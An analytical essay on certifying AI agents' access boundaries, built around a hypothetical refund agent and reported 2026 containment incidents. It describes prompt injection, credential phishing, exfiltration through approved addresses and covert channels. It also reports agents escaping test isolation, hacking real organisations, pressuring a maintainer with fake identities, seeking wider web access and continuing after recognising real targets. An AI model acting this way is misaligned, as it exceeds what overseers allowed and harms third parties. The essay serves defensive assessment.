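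David C recommends a simple rule from a discussion on X: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no tools that a stranger shouldn't use. The refund agent would lose its power to issue refunds as soon as it read a courier's report. The shop could avoid that by having ordinary code extract a single "damaged: yes or no" field from the report, but the agent would then miss anything useful in the rest of it.

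Yu and colleagues enforce a narrower rule, which lets an agent make payments from a simulated bank account only to people whom the user named or has paid before. Without a defence, 46.5% of attacks succeeded. With the rule, no money reached the attacker's account in 288 attempts. In eight of those attempts, however, the agent responded to the attacker's request by paying someone the user had paid before, which the rule allows. The attacker gained nothing, but the user's money still went to the wrong person.

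How much legitimate work such rules block depends on the type of task. On simulated travel tasks, the gate lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 75% to 70%, a difference that may be due to chance. On tasks in the messaging program Slack, the share fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because the agent often has to act on names and links it finds by reading. Some legitimate payments fail for the same reason. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill, the rule blocks the payment, since an attacker could have written that number.

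Rules about whose text the agent has read also fail when a trusted person passes on someone else's instructions. That happened in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The employee had pasted in a prompt that read like ordinary task instructions, and the model-level defences assess an action by what the user intends. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they show that it worked reliably but don't measure how often phishing succeeds in general.

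Limits on files and network traffic work by removing the agent's access, so no software has to judge whether the agent is using it properly. But they can't remove access the agent needs for its work. An employee who pastes a stranger's instructions into the agent still exposes every file and service the task requires.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team then added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

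### Many small permitted actions

Imagine a smaller shop whose refund agent has the same $100 limit on each order but no daily cap. The agent misreads the warranty rule and starts paying for toasters that have simply worn out. Word spreads on a bargain-hunting forum, and 500 customers claim $99 each:

500 × $99 = $49,500

Each customer is signed in and makes a claim on their own order, so the policy engine permits all 500 refunds. A limit on each action does not limit the total unless the number of actions is also limited.

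Suppose the shop adds a daily cap of $2,000 on unapproved refunds. The agent can now pay 20 of these claims, totaling $1,980, before the software sends the next one to staff. The shop can lose at most $2,000 that day, but all 20 refunds are still wrong. Unless someone works out why the queue is full and corrects the agent, it can pay another 20 the next day. After 25 days, all 500 customers have their money and the shop has lost the same $49,500.

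The cap therefore limits how fast the shop can lose money:

total loss ≤ daily cap × number of days until someone intervenes

A patient fraudster may never set off the alarm. If the shop normally pays $1,200 a day in honest refunds, he can add eight false claims of $99 a day and keep the total at $1,992. His false claims would come to about $289,000 a year. Someone who only wants to cause trouble can use up the cap early in the morning, so honest customers have to wait for staff for the rest of the day.

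The shop can add caps for each customer, product and hour. A cap of $300 a day on toaster refunds would have stopped the false claims after three payments. But every extra cap also delays some honest customers, for instance when the shop really has sold a faulty batch. *Bounded Agents* assumes that an attacker can observe which actions succeed and work out where the limits are, so caps that depend on secrecy may stop working.

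Permitted actions can cause harm through their combination as well as their total. For example, an agent permitted to read a confidential document and to send messages outside the company can leak the document by doing one and then the other. A path policy can forbid that sequence only if someone thought of it in advance. For combinations that nobody listed, the shop has to rely on staff who watch for odd patterns, such as toasters making up 40% of a week's refunds when they normally make up 2%.

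### Data that leaves through an approved destination

Claude Cowork could send network traffic only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside party reported that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that same service. The network filter let the traffic through because the address was approved.

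The filter worked as Anthropic had designed it, but the design wrongly assumed that an approved address would lead only to approved recipients, when anyone could hold an account there. Anthropic now thinks of each entry on a list of approved addresses as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function available at that address. If the kettle shop approves a courier's website so that its agent can track parcels, it also allows the agent to use any form on that site for sending a message.

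Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing traffic. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so the agent can't use someone else's account. It has to run on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. The kettle shop has no such control over the courier's accounts. The shop could instead remove the website from the list and write a small service that performs only the tracking lookup.

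Even an approved recipient may receive the wrong data. In Yu and colleagues' simulated travel task, the agent emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address the user had named. The policy allowed the agent to send such details to any address the user had named, so the gate could not distinguish this email from the one the user had asked for. Information-flow rules could have blocked the card numbers if someone had labelled them as secret.

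Lampson (1973) described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, where he asked how to run an untrusted program on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone except its caller. He observed that even when all unauthorised access is blocked, the program can still harm its user by doing its job badly or by leaking the data. He saw no general technical solution to bad work short of certifying the program itself, but bad work at least leaves the user with evidence for a complaint, while a leak usually leaves none. Similarly, a wrong refund appears in the shop's accounts, but a copied list of addresses may not show up in any record.

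Lampson sorted the routes for a leak into three kinds:

- **Storage.** The program writes data to a file that someone else reads later.
- **Legitimate channels.** The program hides data in something it is supposed to send, such as the bill for its services.
- **Covert channels.** The program uses something never meant for communication. For example, it can slow the computer down in a pattern that another program detects.

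A program that can't call any other program can't leak information, but it can't do much useful work either. Lampson instead proposed that the caller determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. Lecture notes from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Lipner, who concluded that systems could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones would slow the systems down unreasonably. For users who can accept a small leak, Lampson had already suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much information a channel can carry.

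The refund agent's payments could leak information, as the bill could in Lampson's example. An amount in whole cents up to $100 can take 10,000 values, or about 13 bits, so four refunds could encode a 16-digit card number. If the tool offered only half or full refunds, each would carry one bit and the same number would take 54 refunds. Restricting the amounts would achieve little while the agent also writes replies to customers, since one sentence can contain the whole number.

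Limiting what the agent reads is more effective. The refund agent never needs a card number, because the refund service pays the original card. The agent sees only the signed-in customer's orders and replies only to that customer, who already knows most of what they contain. An agent that arranges deliveries is harder to confine because it has to send names and addresses to the courier, and any data it must both read and send can leak through a permitted message.

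### Which limits can be put in numbers

Anthropic separates an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access. A boundary limits the damage even when nobody knows how likely a failure is. The damage possible within that limit can still be too great. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the possible damage from its model Claude Mythos Preview too great to release it.

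The ceiling on financial losses is an exact figure. The larger shop's agent can pay out at most $150,000 a day without approval, so a fault that staff stop after three days costs at most $450,000. The shop can decide whether it could survive that loss, and lower the cap if it couldn't.

The boundary limits how many records an agent can leak, but not how much harm the leak causes. If an agent can read 500,000 orders, a leak can expose at most 500,000. Most of those customers would suffer little from having their address exposed, but someone hiding from a violent former partner could be in danger. The shop also can't recover leaked data as it might recover a mistaken payment. The loss from deleted files is easier to estimate, since nightly backups that the agent can't reach limit it to about a day's work.

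The boundary does not usefully limit wrongful refusals of refunds or loans, because the agent can refuse without making a forbidden tool call. The company can measure these refusals only by checking the agent's decisions.

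## Whether boundaries hold in practice

The $150,000 ceiling on the shop's daily losses is guaranteed only while every refund passes through the check and the agent can't tamper with the check. In 2026, conditions like these failed at several organisations that build or test the most capable AI models.

Nobody knows how often access boundaries fail. In September, the Axios journalist Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Some of those may turn out to be harmless, and calculating a failure rate would also require the total number of agent runs. The published cases are more useful for showing which condition failed.

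### Where nobody set a boundary

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, asking each agent to break into a simulated network. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see the models' full capabilities.

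According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

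The agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out into AISI's other systems. They acted through a connection that AISI had deliberately left open. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet.

Instructions might have helped, but they wouldn't have been a boundary. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Broadband Breakfast's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic later found it very hard to steer the model away from the attack once it had begun, even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers.

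Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. That isn't a reliable failure rate even for this exercise, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

A weaker model with no hacking task can also cause trouble if it has open internet access. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the tip was marked as spam.

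### Routes left open by mistake

Anthropic's hacking tests were supposed to have no internet connection. After OpenAI disclosed a serious incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that models in six of those runs had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

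Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments, had left an internet connection open, and neither company knew. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems.

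A model got into someone else's systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't cover every boundary failure, because the boundary also failed in any other run where a connection was open by mistake, even if the model never used it. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs there were.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company, also because of a misconfiguration in one of Irregular's tests. Irregular said this was the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed. One supplier's mistake had therefore broken two customers' boundaries, and businesses that rent the same agent platform could have the same problem.

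OpenAI had a similar failure on 20 September in a training run unrelated to hacking. The agent had to identify a blog post's author using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but a filter blocked the request. It then found that a supporting network service could still reach the internet, and used that service to question the chatbot.

After a successful test question, the agent sent 18 more, four of which asked for ways to get wider web access. OpenAI's safety case for the training had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The filter worked on the traffic it received, but complete mediation failed because some traffic bypassed it.

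### Faults in the enforcing software

The incident OpenAI disclosed on 21 July involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running hacking tests on several models, mainly one built for internal research. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package service that had a limited internet connection.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" this isolation. The agents still found previously unknown faults in the package service and used them to reach the internet. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

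The agents had reached the internet through the same service before, as early as 26 May. After heavy agent activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security team blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. By 8 July, agents had found another way to the internet through the rebuilt version.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident only for the week from 7 to 13 July. For the weeks before that, readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI.

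### Established and custom software

Anthropic found that the established isolation software in its products held, while the components it had written itself failed. The established software included the programs that run virtual machines and the filters that limit which operating system functions a process can call. One of Anthropic's own components, a network filter, let files leave Claude Cowork through an approved address.

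Other failures happened before the user had agreed to anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws of this kind in Claude Code. In the simplest, Claude Code read a project's settings file as it started and ran the commands in it before asking whether the user trusted the folder. If a programmer downloaded a project to review a colleague's change and opened it in Claude Code, anyone who could add settings to that project could run commands on the programmer's computer. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the program wait for the user's answer.

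Anthropic attributes the difference to how much each kind of software has been attacked. Skilled attackers were trying to break the established programs long before AI agents existed, while few people outside Anthropic had examined its custom code. The evidence comes from one company's products, and the custom components were also the newest, so it doesn't show whether a custom component would do better after ten years of use.

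OpenAI's package service complicates the advice to prefer established software, because it was another company's product. But its main purpose was to deliver software to programmers, and OpenAI was relying on it to help contain programs that might attack the service itself. A buyer should probably ask how long a product has been in use and whether it was built to resist hostile programs. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely would also have been hard to meet with a large package service.

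The shop has to write some custom code, because standard isolation software has no built-in rules for who owns an order or how much the agent may refund. The shop can keep those rules to a page, run them on a policy engine that many other companies use, and use established software to isolate files and network traffic.

### Access that grows after approval

A boundary that is sound when approved may later widen through ordinary business decisions. Anthropic says that by May 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that its developers were more productive as a result. It says it would have refused that access outright a year earlier. Nothing had failed, but a certificate from the year before would have described a much narrower boundary.

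Design changes can have the same effect. In Claude Cowork, local connectors link the agent to other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic originally ran them inside the virtual machine, where they were hard to audit, broke when the virtual machine was updated, and couldn't work with local databases. Anthropic then moved them out, so they now run like any other installed program, and a company's administrators decide which ones to allow. An assessor who had studied only the first design would be wrong about what a connector can reach.

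A tool can also change after the shop has approved it. The shop can read the code of a tool installed on its own machines and keep the same version, but the owner of a remote tool can alter it at any time. If a courier added a function for redirecting parcels to its tracking tool, the shop's agent might be able to redirect parcels the next morning. Anthropic continuously reviews the tools in its own directory. It advises treating any others as untrusted and trying them first on fake data.

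The same access can become more dangerous as models improve. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

### How much applies to ordinary deployments

Most of these failures happened in tests or training, often with safeguards deliberately turned off. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. OpenAI later repeated its hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

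The tasks were also unusual. In its test, OpenAI told agents to break into software, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board they had set up. A refund agent rarely faces an impossible task. It also has only two tools and can't run its own code, so it has far fewer ways to look for a gap.

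The AISI figure of 10 runs in 122 therefore doesn't apply to a shop or a bank. But most of the missing safeguards were in the model or in software that monitors it, and a certificate that covers only the access boundary can't count them. If a boundary has held only because the model seldom tested it, the certificate overstates how secure the boundary is.

Some of the failed conditions are also common in ordinary companies. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, compares them to a firewall that blocks traffic while an overlooked connection lets it through. Forescout sells security products, but the comparison fits the Anthropic and September OpenAI cases well, since neither boundary took a sophisticated attack to defeat.

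Some evidence comes from real use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, most of which METR believes happened outside tests. Anthropic's reports on its models account for 21 of the 24 cases, and an OpenAI blog post accounts for the other three. Companies that publish nothing don't appear in such a list, however often their agents misbehave.

After the first two disclosures in July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler concluded in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the disclosures didn't establish an industry pattern, though the risk was no longer hypothetical. Since then, Meta and AISI have reported their own cases, and Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May. Containment failures now look common in developers' tests of hacking ability, but there is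 still little evidence about ordinary business agents.

### Whether more capable models find more gaps

In one OpenAI experiment, a new model got around the restrictions on its outside access. The company had told it to report some results only on Slack, but the public instructions for the benchmark it was working on called for a submission on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model posted the results there. IT Brief reports that it took about an hour to find the weakness, whereas earlier models had failed and given up on that part of the task. If OpenAI had tested the restrictions only with the earlier models, it could easily have concluded that they were sound.

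Anthropic's three incidents give some reason for optimism about newer models. The oldest model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, but carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison, and even the newest model had broken into a real system before it stopped.

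These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities:

chance of escape = chance that the model looks for a gap × chance that it finds one if it looks

Suppose an old model looks for a gap in its access boundary in 1% of its runs and succeeds in 1% of those. It escapes about once in 10,000 runs. A better-behaved successor looks half as often but finds a gap half the time, so it escapes about once in 400 runs. An attacker could make either model search more often by planting instructions to look for a way out, and the successor's greater skill would then matter even more.

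A boundary certificate therefore remains valid after a change of model only to the extent that it is based on the boundary's design. Tests in which an older model found no way around the boundary are weaker evidence once the shop installs a model that is better at finding one.

More capable models can also help defenders. OpenAI says it is investing in using its own models to continuously attack its isolation to find the gaps first.

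### Finding and fixing the faults

Supporters of certifying the boundary can reply that engineers are able to find faults in ordinary software, fix them and test the repair. Once Claude Code waits for the user's consent before reading project settings, an engineer can check every new version for the same mistake. Training offers no comparable assurance. OpenAI's training already penalised what the agent did on 20 September, and the agent did it anyway. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent that action.

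Retesting known failures is useful but limited, because a replay can include only failures that someone has already noticed. Before redeploying the model that had posted its results on GitHub, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. New monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. But the package service that OpenAI rebuilt in July shows that retesting known failures may achieve little when the service has other faults.

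People also can't fix a fault until they notice it, and noticing often took weeks. In a separate case, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on drug spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered this nearly eight weeks later and told the Australian government a month after that. The government said the agent had not reached any personal data.

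| Incident in 2026 | Began | Discovered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet through the package service | 26 May | Full significance understood around 20 July | About eight weeks |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | April | 24 July | About three months |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | Nearly eight weeks |
| AISI's hacking exercise | 25 July | 28 July | Three days |
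| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | 20 September | 12 minutes |

The first delay was only partly technical. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen an agent use the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand how extensive the problem was. In Anthropic's case, the two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything.

Fast detection doesn't guarantee a fast response. In September, a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the expected automatic shutdown didn't happen and staff were unsure whether to stop the run. It continued for about two and a half hours, according to CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*. OpenAI's later review found other cases of outside access that its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. Mediafax adds that when an agent failed to get the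 information it was looking for, the company had sometimes taken this as a sign that the agent hadn't crossed its access boundary.

Delays like these would be expensive for the shop. If the agent bypassed the refund check, it would also bypass the $150,000 daily cap, because the same code enforces both. The shop could ask its payment provider to enforce a separate daily limit on a system that neither the agent nor the shop's refund service can change. That limit would still apply while the shop looked for the fault.

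## What an assessor can test and a certificate can say

OpenAI had tested the isolation that its agents first escaped in May, and the company took about eight weeks to understand the extent of the problem. An outside assessor knows less about the system at first, and a buyer may rely on the assessor's finding for a year. But the assessor mostly has to check ordinary software, which follows the same rules whichever language model is connected to it.

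### Assessing a boundary step by step

The assessor starts by listing every tool, credential and network route the agent can use. *If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who's attesting the agent?*, an opinion article in TechRadar by a director at the compliance software company Vanta, tells companies to count the model services their engineers call, AI features inside software they have bought, other firms' agents, and the servers that connect agents to outside tools. For the refund agent, the assessor would check which functions the application offers the model, which keys its processes can read and which addresses its server can contact. A key that is in use but missing from the shop's own list counts as a finding.

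The assessor next works out the agent's effective permissions, meaning everything it can do once inherited rights are included. This means starting with the agent's login, adding every group the agent belongs to and every program it can instruct, and then adding whatever those give access to until nothing new appears. The result overstates what the agent can do wherever a program checks the requests it receives, so the assessor has to examine each of those checks.

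Suppose the agent's login is directly granted only read access to orders, but it belongs to a group called "support tools". Two years ago, someone put that group inside "order editors" to fix a delivery problem, so the agent can also edit orders. It could repeatedly reset the amount already refunded to zero and pay out another $100 on the same order, and the policy engine would allow it each time.

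The assessor then looks for ways to pay a refund without going through the policy engine. This means finding every program and person with the payment provider's key, and trying to reach the provider, the database and any background services from the agent's own server. The assessor can also match the provider's statement against the engine's log. A payment with no matching "allow" proves that another route exists, but a perfect match doesn't rule one out. File restrictions can be bypassed too. Anthropic warns that a shared folder may contain a link to somewhere else on the computer, so software that checks a path before following the link can let the agent out of the folder.

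Rules can be enforced perfectly and still be the wrong ones, so the assessor compares each permission with the agent's stated purpose. If the shop says the agent refunds damaged goods, it should explain why the agent can also issue vouchers, or remove the voucher tool. The shop's managers decide how much it is prepared to lose, but the assessor can check that a named manager accepted the $150,000 daily cap.

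After that, the assessor bypasses the model and sends forbidden requests straight to the policy engine. A test that goes through the model can fail to reveal a missing check, because a well-behaved model may never make the forbidden request. SC Media gives the example of an agent that passes a vulnerability scan but hands classified files to people who shouldn't see them. The scan tested whether the model resisted planted instructions, but nobody tested whether the search system checked each user's authorisation.

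For the refund agent, the assessor could use the agent's credentials to send these requests, each on a separate $300 order:

| Request | Correct verdict | Fault that a wrong verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| $100.01 on an order with no earlier refund | Escalate | The limit is wrong |
| $60 after an earlier refund of $60 | Escalate | The engine judges each refund separately |
| −$90 | Deny | Negative amounts can lower the running total |
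| $20 on another customer's order | Deny | The engine doesn't check who owns the order |
| Two requests for $90 at the same moment | Allow one, escalate the other | The engine doesn't lock the order |
| $240 with a staff approval for $110 | Escalate | An approval isn't tied to one exact refund |
| "Issue voucher", a tool not on the list | Deny | The engine allows what no rule mentions |

The assessor should also confirm with the payment provider that no forbidden payment went through, because the engine could return an error and still make the payment. SC Media advises testers to try sequences of calls that each look authorised but together exceed the agent's permissions. It also advises them to verify the login system first, since the engine relies on it.

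The last checks cover revocation and records. The assessor cancels a live session token, repeats a request that had worked, and measures how long the system takes to refuse it. The assessor also tries to edit the log with the agent's credentials, and samples changes to rules, settings and group memberships to see who approved each one.

### Proving what a written policy allows

Hand-written test requests cover only the cases someone thought of. If the shop writes its policy in a language designed for analysis, such as Cedar from Amazon Web Services (AWS), software can check every possible request. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains that the analyser translates a policy into mathematical formulas. A solver then either proves that no request can break a stated property or produces one that does.

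AWS illustrates this with a photo-sharing site. The original policy lets owners view and comment on their own photos, and lets everyone do the same with public image files. A developer splits it into three simpler rules, one for owners, one for image files and one that forbids access to anything private. The analyser reports that these rules, which look equivalent to the original, allow less because the ban on private files also locks owners out of their own private photos. After the developer moves the exception for private files into the rule about image files, the analyser proves that the new rules allow exactly the same requests as the original policy.

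The same method could find a hole in the refund policy. Suppose one Cedar rule allows refunds and another forbids any unapproved refund that takes an order's total past $100. A Cedar rule applies only if its condition evaluates to true. If a request contains an extremely large amount, adding it to the running total can produce a number too big for Cedar to store, which causes an error. The rule that forbids the refund then doesn't apply, so the other rule allows it. Few testers would try such an amount, but the analyser would find the hole because its formulas cover errors. The shop could close the hole by making the $100 limit a condition of the rule that allows refunds, so that an error leads to a refusal.

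*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves for these analyses that when the analyser reports that no request breaks a property, none does, and that any counterexample it reports is real. A demonstration tool found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications and typically solved each query in less than 40 milliseconds. At that speed, an assessor could rerun the analysis after every change to a policy.

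The proofs assume that the solver is correct and that the data is well formed. For example, every record the policy mentions must exist, and no group can contain itself. AWS runs a version of the analyser written in a different programming language from the version Torlak verified, and compares the two every day on random tests. This is strong evidence that the production version is correct, but not proof. The analysis also doesn't establish that every refund goes through Cedar or that the order records are accurate.

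### When permissions can change

A proof about today's policy doesn't show how the agent's permissions might change later. In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this problem using a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program in that row has over the thing in that column. A fixed set of commands can create new users and files or change the rights in the table, for instance by letting a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. They asked whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't already contain it.

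They proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly for every such system. Their proof builds a table that simulates a computer program. The rows stand for the program's memory, the rights record what the memory contains, and each command carries out one step. The right leaks if and only if the program eventually stops. Alan Turing had already shown that no general method can tell whether a program will stop, so none can tell whether a right will leak.

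An assessor may still be able to answer the question for a particular system, and several restrictions make a general method possible:

- If no command can create new users, programs or files, the table has a finite number of possible states, and software can in principle check them all.
- If each command makes only one change to the table, the question is decidable, though finding the answer may take far too long in practice.
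- Harrison and Ruzzo later showed that it is also decidable if commands never remove anything and each one depends on a single condition.
- Lipton and Snyder showed in 1977 that under one small, fixed set of rules for passing on rights, the work grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

The shop can avoid the problem by preventing the refund agent from granting rights or creating accounts. Only staff could then change its permissions, and the assessor could check those changes in the records. An agent that starts other agents is harder to assess, because each new agent adds a row to the table. But if each new agent can get rights only from the agent that created it, and only rights that its creator already has, none of the first agent's descendants can hold a right that the first agent lacked.

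### Isolation that hides the agent from monitoring

Strong isolation can make it harder to see what an agent is doing. Companies' security software can't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, for example, and Anthropic accepts that exporting the logs afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that has promised its auditors to monitor every computer could therefore break that promise by isolating an agent this way.

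The objection is weaker for actions that cross the boundary. The refund service can record every payment as it happens, wherever the agent runs. It is mainly events inside the boundary that the company can't see, such as damage to files in a shared folder or failed attempts to get out. Those attempts are useful warnings that something is testing the boundary before it breaks. The isolated environment could send a live record of them to an outside system, but that connection is another route across the boundary, so the assessor has to check that it can't carry anything else.

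An assessor also has to know which protections would still work if the agent took over the isolated environment. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's original virtual machine. Two work from outside its operating system and would hold even if the agent gained full control inside. The other four might not, so a certificate that has to hold against a hostile agent should depend on the outer two.

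### Keeping the finding current

The Vanta director argues in TechRadar that much audit evidence shows only that a control existed at one moment, not that it works today. Vanta sells software that collects evidence continuously, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but access tends to grow after approval. The shop could run the table of forbidden requests every night and alert the assessor if a verdict changes. It could also compare the live policy and settings with the certified versions.

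Cedar's analyser would help the assessor decide which policy changes need review. The certified limits still hold if a new version allows no requests that the old one refused, but the assessor has to examine any that it adds. A stricter policy can still be a mistake, as it was for the photo owners, but that is a problem for the shop's customers and doesn't make the certificate false.

### AIUC-1

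One commercial certificate for AI agents, AIUC-1, already requires regular retesting. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, launched it in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. A company undergoes an annual audit, with technical retests every quarter in between.

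According to Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, AIUC identifies gaps between the company's practices and the standard and helps the company close them. AIUC then tests the agent for problems such as invented answers, prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls, and the auditor reviews the evidence. Zeltser also says that AIUC does the testing, but Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says that the auditor is responsible for it. Sensiba, another audit firm, says that auditors must examine the production code, configuration and logs. Schellman and Sensiba both sell AIUC-1 audits.

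Mindgard, which sells testing software, puts the number of attack scenarios at more than 5,000. These aren't independent random samples of an agent's future work, because many are variations on the same attack and a real attacker can try something new. Passing 5,000 of them therefore doesn't establish the 95% upper bound of about 0.06% on the agent's failure rate that 5,000 independent samples would. The tests also go through the model, which may not attempt the action, so a pass doesn't show that the policy engine would have blocked it. The auditor's code review could settle that, if it covers the enforcement point.

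A quarterly test can be out of date within days if the provider replaces the model. The certificate lasts 12 months and reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the results of the latest retest. Mindgard found no published procedure for what happens when an agent fails a retest.

Zeltser warns that the vendor is free to choose the scope and that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls. Mindgard says the safety area does require attack tests, so a buyer should ask to see the tests behind each claim.

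Zeltser is more concerned that AIUC has too many roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The security researcher Zack Korman sees a conflict of interest at every step.

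AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. One of them, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance offers a third way to align incentives, since regulation is hard to get right and AI companies are already retreating from voluntary promises.

The reply is partly persuasive, but it would be stronger if AIUC paid the claims itself. According to Mindgard, a licensed insurer issues the policies and pays the claims, while AIUC earns a commission that may fall when losses rise. The incentive from insurance also covers only losses that lead to claims, and a customer who wrongly loses a $64 refund is unlikely to make a claim. An insurer can also respond to a risky agent by charging more instead of withholding the certificate.

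AIUC-1 examines the agent more directly than either of the older schemes, but none of the three is a certificate for an access boundary:

| Document | What it covers | Main evidence | Would it establish the $100 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Controls in a system that the company describes | Samples from a period, usually 6 to 12 months | Only if the limit is one of the controls tested |
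| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI | Audits of its processes, with yearly follow-ups | No |
| AIUC-1 certificate | One agent, chosen by its vendor | Annual audit and quarterly attack tests | Only if the auditor examined the code that enforces it |
| Boundary certificate | Everything the agent can reach and do | Design review, policy analysis and direct tests | Yes, under stated assumptions |

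### Who may act as assessor

In most places, anyone can offer to audit an AI system. California's AB 1405, signed on 9 September 2026, will allow only registered auditors to sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" there from 1 January 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes such an audit as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

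That definition probably doesn't cover a voluntary certificate for the refund agent's $100 limit if no California law requires the limit. It could cover an audit of the lending agent's controls if state law required those controls. Neither new law requires companies to be audited.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the independence rules. An auditor can't have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit within the past 12 months. The auditor must state the scope, results and limitations of the audit in its report and keep the report for at least ten years. Licensed accountants automatically satisfy some of these requirements.

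AIUC helps companies fix their gaps and then tests the result, which could conflict with those rules if an AIUC-1 assessment ever counted as a covered audit. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and doesn't give advice, which is closer to what California requires.

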